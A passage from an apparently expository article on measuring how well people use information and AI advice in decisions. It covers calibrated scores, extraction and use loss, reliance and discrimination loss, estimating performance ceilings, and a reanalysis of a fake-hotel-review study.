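| Ann | 2%, 2%, 8%, 8% | −7.96 | −5.69 | 0 | 2.27 |
| Ben | 8%, 8%, 8%, 8% | −7.96 | −7.96 | 2.27 | 0 |
| Cara | 20%, 20%, 40%, 40% | −9.20 | −5.69 | 0 | 3.51 |
| Dan | 8%, 8%, 20%, 20% | −5.69 | −5.69 | 0 | 0 |

Ann never salts, so she earns the baseline of −7.96, but that score alone doesn't show how much she learned from the chart. When she says 2%, the true chance of freezing is 0.62% or 4.78%, which average to 2.7%. When she says 8%, it is 10.56% or 15.87%, which average to 13.2%. An ideal decision-maker who knew this would leave the ground bare after a 2%, losing 2.70 points on average, and salt after an 8%, losing 8.68. The two answers are equally common, so the calibrated score is −5.69, the full benchmark. Ann saw everything in the chart that mattered for the decision, and she fell 2.27 points short of the benchmark only because her answers were too low.

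Ben has the same raw score, but his answer never changes, so the ideal decision-maker learns nothing from it and does no better than he did. A better chart might help him, whereas Ann needs to learn what her percentages mean.

Cara salts every night, like the participant in the earlier example who might have feared ice or never looked at the chart. Her stated chances show that she did read it. If the experiment had asked only whether to salt, her calibrated score would have been −7.96, and nobody could have distinguished her from someone who ignored the forecast. Dan's percentages are too high, but they fall on the right sides of the threshold, so his errors cause him no loss.

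If participants choose between two actions and score above the baseline, recalibration can never improve their score. The ideal decision-maker can follow their choices, reverse them, or take one action throughout. Taking one action throughout earns at most the baseline. Reversing earns the sum of what the two constant actions would earn, minus the participants' score, and this is less than the baseline. The best policy is therefore to follow the participants, so the use loss is always zero, and a zero does not show that people used their information well. Wu and colleagues suggest asking for probabilities or offering more than two actions instead.

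### Fantasy sports players and bus passengers

The experiments by Kale and Fernandes, for which Wu and colleagues had calculated the incentives, show how the division works on real answers. In Kale's experiment, participants saw charts of the scores a fantasy sports team could expect with and without a new player. The player cost 1 million in play money, and a win earned 3.17 million. The team's chance of winning was 50% without the player and one of eight higher values with the player. Hiring the player was worth the price if the chance of winning with the player was above 81.5%.

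Participants made this choice and also stated the probability that the team would score more with the player than without. They earned money for their choices but not for the accuracy of their stated probabilities. Because the average score without the player was always the same, each stated probability corresponds to exactly one chance of winning. The hiring threshold of 81.5% corresponds to a stated probability of about 74%. Wu and colleagues could therefore score each stated probability as if the participant had hired the player whenever that probability implied they should, which put both kinds of answer on one scale.

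On that scale, Wu and colleagues put the rational baseline at 1.57 million per decision and the benchmark at 1.77 million. Never hiring earns half of 3.17 million, or 1.585 million, so the published baseline looks slightly too low, though by less than a tenth of the value of information. They calculated the scores by simulating the experiment 100 times, with 160 people for each of four types of chart, using statistical models fitted to the participants' answers.

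The hiring choices scored well above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark. The stated probabilities scored closer to the baseline, but recalibrating them raised their score to roughly the level of the choices. Wu and colleagues report losses for eight versions of the charts. Excluding the losses that must be zero arithmetically, they range from 14% to 44% of the value of information. For the stated probabilities, the extraction loss was smallest with a dot plot and largest with an animation of possible outcomes. Participants may have stopped watching the animation too early, while the ideal decision-maker watches long enough to learn the whole distribution.

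Kale and colleagues noticed that the charts that were best for stating probabilities were not always best for choosing. They suggested that people might use different rules of thumb for the two tasks, perceive a probability in one way and weigh it in another, or have taken less care over the unpaid question. Wu and colleagues object that people were getting much of the information from the charts and making nearly the best choices that information allowed. They think people struggled to express what they had learned as the probability that one score beats another, which is harder to read off the charts than the chance of winning and matters less directly to the choice.

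The reanalysis is good evidence against carelessness, because careless answers would be noisy and recalibration cannot remove noise. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that people distort probabilities when they state or weigh them. If everyone shrank their probabilities towards 50% in the same way, each answer would still correspond to one undistorted probability, and recalibration would undo the distortion completely. A high calibrated score therefore shows that the answers contained the information, but not why they were miscalibrated.

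In Fernandes's experiment, participants chose which minute to arrive at a bus stop. They earned coins for time spent on other things beforehand and for time at their destination, and lost coins for waiting. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for the next one. The experiment had three payoff schemes, which Wu and colleagues analysed separately.

| Payoff scheme | Rational baseline (coins) | Rational benchmark (coins) | Value of information (coins) | Share of that value in participants' answers |
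|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1078.7 | 1171.8 | 93.1 | over 80% |
| 2 | 767.5 | 852.0 | 84.6 | over 65%, but 47% for the display without uncertainty |
| 3 | 1850.2 | 1919.4 | 69.3 | over 61% |

Participants' raw scores were mostly above the baseline, although people who saw an interval in the third scheme scored slightly below it. Participants' arrival times varied with the forecasts in a way that an ideal decision-maker could have used, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the loss was use loss. That loss was largest for people who saw intervals and smallest for people who saw a curve of the cumulative probability that the bus had arrived. The amount of information people extracted varied less between charts than their scores did.

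The reanalysis also changed the ranking of the displays. Fernandes and colleagues had ranked a plot with 50 dots first. Wu and colleagues ranked it fourth, fourth and eighth in the three schemes, with text descriptions first in all three. The rankings differ partly because Wu and colleagues averaged over all 40 trials, while the original ranking used only the last trial. Wu and colleagues also could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs. They report that their figures are within 100 coins of the originals, but the value of information is at most 93 coins, so the discrepancy could be larger than the effects they were measuring. The finding that use loss dominates may well be right, but the ranking and the exact percentages need a replication.

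### What recalibration can get wrong

The calibrated score includes a correction that people did not make themselves. Ann earned −7.96. A decision-maker who knew, from a record of her answers and the outcomes, that her answer of 8% should be read as 13% would earn −5.69. The calculation doesn't show that Ann could be trained, or that she would earn −5.69 if she were. The score is a better guide to what someone else could do with her answers, provided they have such a record.

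The two losses do not always match the causes their names suggest. If participants lose points because the experimenter never told them how common the state is, Wu and colleagues count that as use loss. For this reason, Hullman concedes that describing the two losses as failures to extract and to use information is a simplification.

An auction experiment suggests that a large extraction loss can also come from people who read the signal correctly. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025) gave each participant an item that cost 85 coins and asked them to sell it in competition with a computer. The lower bid won, and the winner received the amount they bid. A bid just above 85 wins often but earns almost nothing. The best bid depends on how the computer is likely to bid, which participants could see on a chart, but many bid close to 85 whatever the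 chart showed. Bids that hardly vary carry little information, so recalibration could raise these participants' score to about that of the best fixed bid, which is the rational baseline, but not much further. The gap between their score and that baseline would count as use loss, and almost the whole value of the information on the chart would count as extraction loss.

Kayongo and colleagues then ran a second experiment with training in which the outcome of each bid was certain. Participants bid better while outcomes stayed certain, but returned to their old level when chance was reintroduced. If they had been unable to read the charts, the training should have helped in both settings. Kayongo and colleagues conclude that participants preferred a likely win to a larger expected profit, and some participants described their strategy that way. On this account, participants could read the charts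 well enough but had a goal that the payoff did not reward. The calibrated score measures the information in people's answers, which can be much less than the information they took from the charts.

Pooling participants can shift a loss from use to extraction. Suppose a researcher recalibrates Ann and Dan together. Ann says 8% on risky nights and Dan says 8% on safe ones, so the pooled chance of freezing after an answer of 8% is 7.96%, and the ideal decision-maker does not salt. It also does not salt after an answer of 2%, only after 20%. Ann and Dan took the same actions, so the calibrated score equals their average raw score of −6.82. The researcher would report a use loss of zero and an extraction loss of 1.13 points, half the value of information. In fact, both participants extracted all the information, and the entire loss came from how Ann used it.

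Recalibrating each person separately would avoid this, but it needs many answers from each. Over 32 nights, the number of trials in Kale's experiment, Ann would see only two or three freezes, too few to establish what her 8% means. Even pooled data can have too few answers at each stated probability, because few people give exactly the same number. Wu and colleagues therefore grouped the probabilities in Kale's experiment into bins two percentage points wide. Wider bins lower the calibrated score because they mix answers that mean different things. Very narrow bins raise it because a few chance outcomes can determine what an answer appears to mean.

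### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

When the signal includes advice from an AI, researchers usually want to know whether people rely on it too much or too little. The common standard for appropriate reliance is to follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that this standard leads to contradictions and replace it with a second way of dividing the behavioral loss.

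They treat the final decision as a choice between two answers, the person's own answer $h$ and the AI's answer $\hat y$. When these agree there is nothing to choose, so the *reliance level* counts only disagreements:

$$\gamma=\Pr[a=\hat y\mid \hat y\neq h].$$

The lower reference point, $R_{\text{alone}}$, is now the better of the average scores of the person alone and the AI alone, rather than the rational baseline used in the earlier sections. The upper one, $R_{\text{choice}}$, is now the average score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and adopts whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The difference between them, $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$, is the most that choosing between their answers in this way could add.

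Between these points, Guo and colleagues place a third quantity, the *reliance-constrained benchmark* $R^m(\gamma)$. This is the best average score available to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI in a fixed share $\gamma$ of disagreements. To compute it, the researcher ranks a participant's disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the person's. The ideal decision-maker then accepts the AI's answer from the top of the list until it has followed the AI as often as the participant did. The loss divides at that point:

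$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R_{\text{choice}}-R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta_{\text{choice}}},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m(\gamma)-B}{\Delta_{\text{choice}}}.$$

Reliance loss is the performance people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what they lose by following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a participant and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The table gives the chance that the AI is right.

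| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the AI is right | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Ideal decision-maker | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | own | own | own | own |
| Ideal, but must follow the AI eight times | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | own | own |
| Participant | own | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | own |

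Always following the AI gives 5.8 right answers on average, and always keeping one's own answer gives 4.2, so $R_{\text{alone}}$ is 5.8. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the first six cases and expects 7.6 right answers, so $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ is 1.8. The participant follows the AI eight times. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it eight times would expect 7.0 right answers, so the reliance loss is 0.6 answers, or 33% of $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$. The participant's expected number of right answers is 5.6, because one of the two recommendations they rejected was among the AI's best. The discrimination loss is therefore 1.4 answers, or 78% of $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$. The losses add up to more than 100% because the participant does worse than the AI alone.

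By the common standard, the participant mainly relies on the AI too much, since they can expect to follow 3.3 wrong recommendations and reject only 1.1 right ones. Yet they would have done better by following the AI every time, which suggests they rely on it too little. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published experiments. Their division of the losses shows why neither description helps much here. Teaching the participant to recognise the AI's stronger cases could gain 1.4 correct answers without changing how often they follow it. After that, lowering their reliance to the ideal rate would gain only another 0.6.

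A participant can also rely on the AI at exactly the ideal rate and still do badly. Someone who followed the AI on cases 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 would match the ideal rate of 60% but expect only 5.2 right answers. Conversely, if the person and the AI were equally likely to be right on every case, every reliance level would score the same, and none could be called a mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance by the payoff lost, not by its distance from the ideal rate.

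The calibrated score is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve with only the information in participants' answers, whereas the reliance-constrained benchmark is what one would achieve with all the information while following the AI as often as participants did. Discrimination loss can therefore include both information that participants never noticed and information they noticed but misapplied. Guo and colleagues add that it can come from participants misjudging the AI's chance of being right or their own, and that their method does not separate these.

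Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Fogliato and colleagues, people judged whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the defendant's profile, and the other judged first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may have brought people closer to the right rate of following the AI without helping them tell when it was right.

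This comparison has a weakness, because people who saw the recommendation from the start never answered without it. The researcher has to estimate what they would have said, and the reliance level depends on that estimate. The conference version of the framework assumes that people answer before they see the advice. A later version assumes only that they have an internal model they could have answered from, which allows more experiments but makes their own answer harder to observe.

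Participants in this experiment gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues report that participants were better at giving probabilities, but some of that difference comes from the scoring, so the higher score does not by itself show better judgment. Both kinds of answer earned 1 minus the squared distance from the outcome, so someone who thinks re-arrest has a 60% chance expects 0.76 for saying 60% and only 0.60 for saying yes.

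The method also lets the decision-maker choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge does not suit every task. If a person values a house at \$300,000, the AI says \$340,000 and the person settles on \$325,000, the formula counts this as not following the AI at all, although the person moved more than halfway. A blend of the two answers may also be better than either. Even in a multiple-choice test, an explanation might lead someone to reject both their own answer and the AI's and pick a third. In such cases people can score above $R_{\text{choice}}$, and the calculation misses part of the loss or gain.

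Dividing by $\Delta_{\text{choice}}$ is a problem when the AI is better than the person on nearly every case. The ideal decision-maker then gains almost nothing by choosing between them, so a small shortfall in points becomes a very large percentage. Ranking the cases is a more basic problem. In the example, the chance that the AI was right on each case was known. In an experiment, the researcher has to estimate that chance from whether the AI was right, often on a text that appears only once or a few times.

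## Estimating the ceiling when explanations are images or text

The worked examples so far stated the chance of each outcome. In a study with reviews or X-rays, the researcher has only the cases and their outcomes, and must estimate from them how often each signal goes with each state. This is hard because a particular review or X-ray usually appears only once. If the one review with a certain wording was fake, the estimate is that this wording always means fake. An ideal decision-maker using such estimates gets every case right, so its score of 100% does not measure how informative the reviews are.

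If researchers estimate the ceiling too high, they will fault participants for missing information that was never there. If they estimate it too low, they may conclude that the signals contained little useful information when their own method lost it.

### Why random labels can look predictable

Suppose a researcher labels reviews as genuine or fake by flipping a coin. Nothing in the text predicts the label, so no reader can expect to be right more than half the time. The researcher sorts the reviews into groups of similar texts, and the ideal decision-maker guesses the more common label in each group.

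| Reviews per group | Score on the same reviews | Score on new reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

If each label is a coin flip, groups of four split 4–0 an eighth of the time, 3–1 half the time and 2–2 three-eighths of the time. Guessing the more common label in each group is right 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, respectively, or 69% on average. The excess over 50% is roughly 40 points divided by the square root of the group size, so reducing it to one point takes about 1,600 reviews per group.

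Statisticians call this *overfitting*. The usual check is to choose the guesses from one part of the data, the training set, and score them on the rest, the test set. But the test score tends to be too low, because guesses learned from a few cases are sometimes wrong. Suppose 60% of the reviews in a group are fake and ten of the group's reviews are in the training set. An ideal decision-maker who knew the true share would score 60%. Guessing the more common label in the training set scores about 65% there on average, and about 55% on new reviews. If 80% of the reviews are fake, the two figures are 80% and 79%. Overfitting is therefore worst for groups in which the possible actions are almost equally good.

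### An upper and a lower bound

When Guo and colleagues applied their reliance framework to published experiments, they calculated the ceiling in two ways. For the upper bound, they treated the data as the true distribution, with no grouping. Their decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, so the upper bound is the share of cases in which at least one was right.

This upper bound assumes a decision-maker with perfect hindsight, who follows the AI exactly when the AI is right. That is the common standard of appropriate reliance, which the framework was meant to replace. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results, then repeated the analysis with the lower bound and report that their conclusions held.

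The lower bound came from k-means, which represents each case as a list of numbers and sorts the cases into $k$ groups around $k$ averages. An ideal decision-maker who knew the true distribution could sort the cases the same way, and ignoring the differences within each group would not improve its decisions. So the payoff from the groups, if estimated accurately, is at most the true ceiling. But with the coin-flip labels and groups of 100, the estimated "lower bound" would be 54%, above the true ceiling of 50%.

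To limit this error, Guo and colleagues chose the number of groups, $k$, by cross-validation, which compares scores on training and test sets. A larger $k$ brings the score closer to the ceiling but widens the gap between training and test scores. They chose $k$ to balance these effects but give no formula, so two careful researchers could choose different values.

They also calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the study's data and recalculating the ceiling for each. These intervals show how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, but not whether it is too high. With coin-flip labels and no grouping, every sample gives a ceiling of 100%, so the interval has no width and is centred on the wrong number. The intervals can also be too narrow. In the imaginary study that Guo and colleagues use to explain the method, 200 people give 20 answers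 each, and the procedure samples from the 4,000 answers as if they were unrelated.

### Grouping cases and explanations together

To compare the value of a case, a prediction and an explanation, a researcher needs consistent ceilings for all three. Grouping the cases separately from the predictions and explanations can break this consistency. In the earlier example with four types of case, suppose the researcher groups type 1 with type 3 and type 2 with type 4. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the group would score 60%, while one who saw only explanation B would score 80%. The explanation would appear to contain more information than the case from which a program computed it, which Proposition 1 rules out.

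For their paper on the value of explanations, Guo and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids this problem:

1. Split the cases at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Sort the explanations into groups by similarity.
3. Take the cases that share both a prediction and an explanation group, and sort them into smaller groups by similarity.
4. In the training half, count how often each state occurs in each case group, and pick the best action for those frequencies.
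5. Score these actions on each half and on all the cases. Reject the grouping unless the training score is less than 0.01 above the test score.
6. Repeat for different numbers of groups, and keep the accepted grouping with the highest score on all the cases.

Every case group then has a single prediction and a single explanation group. Both can be known from the case group, so they remain garblings of the case. If a study compares several kinds of explanation, the researcher must group them jointly in step 2 so that each case group has a single explanation group of each kind.

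The drawback of this consistency is that the groups are small. Guo and colleagues tried between 10 and 100 groups in their applications. With two possible predictions and ten explanation groups, there are at least 20 case groups, so a study with 400 reviews would have about 20 reviews in each, ten of them in the training half. If the labels were coin flips, the training score would be about 62% and the test score about 50%, and the algorithm would almost certainly reject the grouping, as it should. If the model gave its predictions as whole percentages, there could be 101 different predictions and at least 1,010 case groups, so the researcher would have to round the predictions first and lose some of their information.

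The limit of 0.01 is also very strict for a small study. Suppose the true score is 80% and each half has 200 cases. Even with no overfitting, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4 points, so whether a grouping passes is largely luck. A test half with many easy cases helps a grouping pass and also raises its final score. Choosing the highest score among several groupings adds to this bias.

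Guo and colleagues also write that they select the grouping that does best on held-out data, but their algorithm selects the one that does best on all the cases, including the half that determined the actions. This discrepancy has a limited effect. If the halves are equal in size, the score on all the cases is the average of the two halves' scores, so the limit stops it from exceeding the test score by more than half a point. The larger bias comes from using the same test half both to choose the grouping and to report its score. Researchers with enough data could remove this bias by reserving a third set of cases for the final score.

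### Training a model to predict the state

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, the same researchers estimate the ceiling without groups. They train one model to predict the state from the signal and people's decisions, and another to predict it from the decisions alone. For each case, they take the best action under each model's probabilities and score it against the actual state. The average difference between the two scores is the estimated value of adding the signal to people's decisions.

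They advise cross-validating the models and checking their calibration, which means checking that events a model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A poorly calibrated model may recommend an action in situations where another would consistently do better. They prove that correcting all such mistakes would raise the estimated value by at most twice the model's calibration error times the range of the payoffs.

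This guarantee does not cover information that the model did not learn. A model that gave a 50% chance of state 1 to all four types of case would be perfectly calibrated, because half of all cases have state 1. Its estimated ceiling would be 50%, while the true ceiling is 80%.

To see how much the choice of model matters, the researchers used three kinds of model to estimate the value of chest X-rays for predicting heart disease. The payoff was a quadratic score between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

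| Model | Score | Calibration error | Estimated value of the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is more than 40% above the lowest, although the X-rays are the same. The guarantee doesn't help much, because twice the calibration error is between 0.052 and 0.078, nearly as large as the estimates.

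The order of the estimates is also puzzling. The value of the X-ray should be the score minus the baseline, and the baseline does not depend on the model, so the neural network, which has the highest score, should also have the highest value. But subtracting the last column from the first gives three different baselines, 0.748, 0.733 and 0.777. The scores and the values may come from different parts of the data. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show which estimate to believe.

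A safer way to use several models is to score each on new cases. No method of choosing actions can beat the true ceiling on average, so each score estimates a lower bound on it. The highest score gives the tightest bound, although picking the highest of many noisy scores biases the estimate slightly upward.

Another way to avoid overfitting is to describe each case by a few simple features. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of manipulated videos that labelled each video with seven yes-or-no features, such as whether it was blurry or showed a flickering face, which gives only 128 possible combinations. However, a ceiling estimated from these labels covers only what they record, and the participants watched the whole video.

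### When participants see more than the ideal decision-maker

The other grouping methods have the same weakness. They replace the review or X-ray with something simpler, so the ceiling applies only to people who see the simpler version. A participant who reads the whole review may notice a detail that the grouping left out and score above the ceiling.

Guo and colleagues therefore say that researchers who estimate a ceiling from groups should show participants the grouped signals too. For X-rays, they suggest superimposing the images in each group into a composite. They warn that this isn't enough if the model makes its predictions from the original images, because the predictions and explanations could contain information that the composite lacks. People who saw the predictions and explanations could then exceed the ceiling for the composite. Researchers would also have to run the model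 and the explanation program on the composites.

Composites are difficult to use with text, because there is no obvious way to combine 20 hotel reviews into one. Testing people on composites would also reveal little about people who read the original reviews. Composites cannot be used at all in a reanalysis of an old experiment, because the participants have already read the originals. In these cases, a ceiling estimated from groups is only a rough guide to what the texts contained, and a participant may score above it for reasons other than luck.

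The ceiling also depends on how the researcher measures similarity. A method that compares the words in two reviews will treat "the room was clean" and "the room was not clean" as similar. A language model might separate these, but group together two reviews that differ only in whether the writer names a street near the hotel. If such details distinguish genuine reviews from fake ones, grouping the reviews this way will lose that information. Researchers can't tell in advance which details matter, so they should calculate the ceiling with several measures of similarity and report how much it changes.

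### How other fields estimate the same ceiling

Researchers in statistics and machine learning outside this group have long studied the *Bayes error rate*, the lowest error rate that any classification method could achieve with the given signals. If the payoff is accuracy, the rational benchmark is 100% minus the Bayes error rate.

*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) calls estimating this rate from a finite dataset "inherently difficult" and traces attempts back to 1975. Some estimators model the distribution of the signals, some measure the distance between the distributions for different labels, and others use the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) gives estimators and proves that they approach the exact rate as the data grow, and how fast.

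The best-known bound uses the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of the most similar case in the data. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data its error rate is at most twice the Bayes error rate. For two labels, if the classifier's error rate is $e$, the Bayes error rate $E^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2e}}{2}\;\le\;E^*\;\le\;e.$$

In the example with four types of case, the nearest neighbour of a case is another case of the same type. When the chance of state 1 is $p$, the two cases have different states with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 18% for types 1 and 4 and 42% for types 2 and 3, so the classifier's average error rate is 30%. By the formula, the Bayes error rate is between 18.4% and 30%, so the ceiling on accuracy is between 70% and 81.6%, a range that includes the true ceiling of 80%.

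*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses this bound in computer security, to put a limit on how well any attacker could work out which website someone is visiting. The guarantee holds for any measure of similarity, but only with unlimited data. In a study with 400 reviews, the most similar review may have little in common with the one in question, so it still matters how the texts are compared.

Simulations show that such bounds can be unreliable in small samples. *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) tested its bounds on data drawn from two known bell-shaped distributions, so the true error was available for comparison. With 5,000 samples, one of the lower bounds on the error was close to the true value. With 50 samples, it varied much more and often rose above the true value. In a study of explanations, the same mistake would set the ceiling below what participants could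 achieve.

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) adds that a set of samples may happen to be unusually easy or difficult, so even the ideal classifier's error rate on it can be far from the long-run rate. Any estimator therefore needs a minimum number of samples, and real estimators often need many more.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) avoids these problems by estimating the Bayes error rate from the probability of each label for each case, without using the cases themselves. Studies of explanations rarely have these probabilities. For the four types, the less likely label has a probability of 10%, 30%, 30% and 10%, and the average of 20% is the Bayes error rate. If the probabilities are noisy, the estimate has a small bias, which a modified version of the method removes.

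Probabilities are hard to obtain for reviews because each hotel review has one fixed label, genuine or fake. Asking 50 judges would measure how suspicious the review looks to them, which may be very different from how often such reviews are fake.

Finally, *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable error for a particular dataset, without assuming that it is a random sample. The researcher must still choose a distance measure and a rule for the threshold, so the choice that makes grouping uncertain remains. The bounds also describe only that dataset, whereas the benchmark is about cases in general.

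### Information that people have and the data lack

Participants may also know something that was never recorded. If they do, as explained earlier, adding their unaided decisions to the recorded case can raise the ceiling. Guo and colleagues use this as a test, and adopt the higher ceiling if the two differ. (Their paper prints the higher ceiling on both sides of the comparison, but the next sentence makes the intended test clear.)

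The test has to combine the decisions with the case data, because information that is useless alone can be valuable in combination. Guo and colleagues give the example of a state that depends on whether two random bits match. Suppose the data contain one bit, and a person sees the other and answers yes whenever it is 1. The person's answers are no better than guessing, but anyone with both the answers and the data knows the state.

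Estimation errors can produce false positives in this test. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a researcher has groups of eight reviews. Guessing the more common label in each group scores about 64% on those same reviews. Now suppose participants also answer at random, and four reviews in each group happen to get a yes and four a no. Splitting the groups by answer leaves groups of four, and the score rises to about 69%. The participants appear to have private information, though they have none. The researcher can avoid this by using new reviews to compare the ceilings with and without the participants' answers.

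Even on new cases, a positive result has two possible explanations. Participants may know something that the reviews do not contain, or they may have used something in the text that the researcher's grouping discarded. Either way, the first ceiling was too low and should be raised. In the first case, the researcher should also look for what is missing from the data, and in the second, improve the grouping.

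### When the payoff is uncertain

The calculations so far assume a known payoff, but doctors may disagree about how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless biopsy. As the earlier discussion of payoffs described, Guo and colleagues deal with this by considering every threshold at which someone might switch between two actions. They do this with *V-shaped scoring rules*, one for each threshold $\mu$. If a person reports the probability $r$, and the state $s$ is 0 or 1, the rule for thresholds up to one half is

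$$u_\mu(r,s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac12-\dfrac12\cdot\dfrac{s-\mu}{1-\mu} & \text{if } r\le\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac12\cdot\dfrac{s-\mu}{1-\mu} & \text{if } r>\mu.\end{cases}$$

For thresholds above one half, the two states change places. With a threshold of 25%, a report above it scores 1 if the state is 1 and 1/3 if it is 0. A report at or below it scores 0 if the state is 1 and 2/3 if it is 0. Missing the event therefore costs 1 point and a false alarm costs a third of a point. Someone who believes the chance is $q$ and reports honestly expects

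$$\frac12+\frac{|q-\mu|}{2(1-\mu)},$$

which, plotted against $q$, is a V with its lowest point at the threshold.

These V-shaped rules are useful because every other payoff can be built from them when there are two states. For any list of actions, the best expected payoff plotted against belief is a line that bends upwards wherever the best action changes. That line is the sum of a straight line and a weighted V for each bend. The straight part has the same expected value whatever signal the decision-maker sees, because an ideal decision-maker's beliefs average out to the prior. So if one signal is at least as valuable as another under every V-shaped rule, it is at least as valuable under every payoff. Guo and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Hu and Wu.

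Often neither signal is more useful at every threshold. In the example with four types, someone who sees only the model's prediction puts the chance of state 1 at either 63.3% or 10%, while someone who sees only explanation B puts it at either 80% or 20%. If a person acts whenever the chance is above 15%, explanation B has no value, because the person acts on both of its labels. The prediction has some value because it identifies the type 4 cases, in which the person should not act. The prediction is more useful at thresholds between 10% and 30%, and explanation B is more useful between 30% and 80%.

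Guo and colleagues also suggest that comparing each signal's lowest value across thresholds can approximate a ranking that holds for every payoff. This can fail, as it does in the example. The prediction has the higher lowest value over thresholds from 15% to 50%, but someone with a threshold of 50% would be better off with explanation B. To rank two signals for every payoff, a researcher has to compare them at each threshold. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* does this for chest X-ray models, in steps of 0.01.

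Comparing signals across thresholds is harder when the ceilings are estimated, because two signals of similar value will switch rank at some thresholds by chance. A researcher who checks a hundred thresholds needs to allow for error at each. The grouping should also change with the payoff. If the payoff is accuracy, the researcher loses nothing by merging a group in which 60% of reviews are fake with one in which 90% are, since the best guess for both is "fake". A moderator who removes reviews only when the chance of a fake is above 75% would treat the two groups differently, so a ceiling calculated from groups chosen for accuracy could be too low for that moderator.

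## Reanalysis of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested whether a model's predictions and explanations help people tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Guo and colleagues have reanalysed the data twice. In 2024 they found that people who saw the model's predictions did worse than the model alone, whatever explanation came with the predictions. In 2026 they found that explanations raised people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. Both findings can be true because the two reanalyses compare people's scores with different baselines.

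### The experiment

The dataset contains 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and half are fakes written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Lai and Tan used 80% of the reviews to train a linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights in a review. It classified 87% of the remaining 320 reviews correctly.

The participants were also Mechanical Turk workers. Each practiced on three reviews, learned the correct answers, and then judged 20 of the 320 test reviews. They earned a dollar, plus two cents for each correct answer. Lai and Tan assigned 80 people to each of nine groups, so each review got five answers in every group.

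| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 51.1% |
| Ten highlighted words | slightly above control |
| Ten highlighted words, shaded by weight (heatmap) | slightly above control |
| The most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one (examples) | slightly above control |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and examples | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
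| Prediction and ten words highlighted at random | about 69% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlighted words were the ten with the largest weights. Lai and Tan did not show whether a word pointed towards a genuine or a fake review, because that would have revealed the prediction. The accuracy for random highlights is the prediction-only group's 61.9% plus the gain that Guo and colleagues estimated in 2026.

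Without help, people did no better than guessing. Explanations without a prediction helped only a little, and the improvement from examples was not statistically significant. Seeing the prediction helped more, and adding a heatmap made people nearly as accurate as those who saw the prediction and knew how reliable the model was. Lai and Tan therefore suggest that designers could use heatmaps to improve people's decisions while putting less pressure on them to defer to the model.

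Participants had a modest incentive to follow the model. A participant who guessed would get ten answers right on average and earn $1.20, while one who always followed the model would get 17.4 right and earn about $1.35. But Lai and Tan told only one of these groups how accurate the model was, so the others could not know that following it paid better.

### Why people could hardly beat the model

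In 2024, Guo and colleagues applied their reliance framework to the five groups that saw a prediction. The framework's lower reference point in this study is the model's 87% accuracy, because the model alone did better than people alone. All five groups scored below 87%, and so would an ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model as rarely as participants did.

The ceiling was only slightly higher than the model's score, and a rough calculation suggests why. If people's unaided answers are right on half of the reviews that the model gets wrong, then people are right and the model is wrong on about 6.5% of all reviews. Someone who knew in hindsight which answer to trust on each review would therefore score about 93.5%, but a decision-maker without hindsight would have to find the model's mistakes from the text of the reviews.

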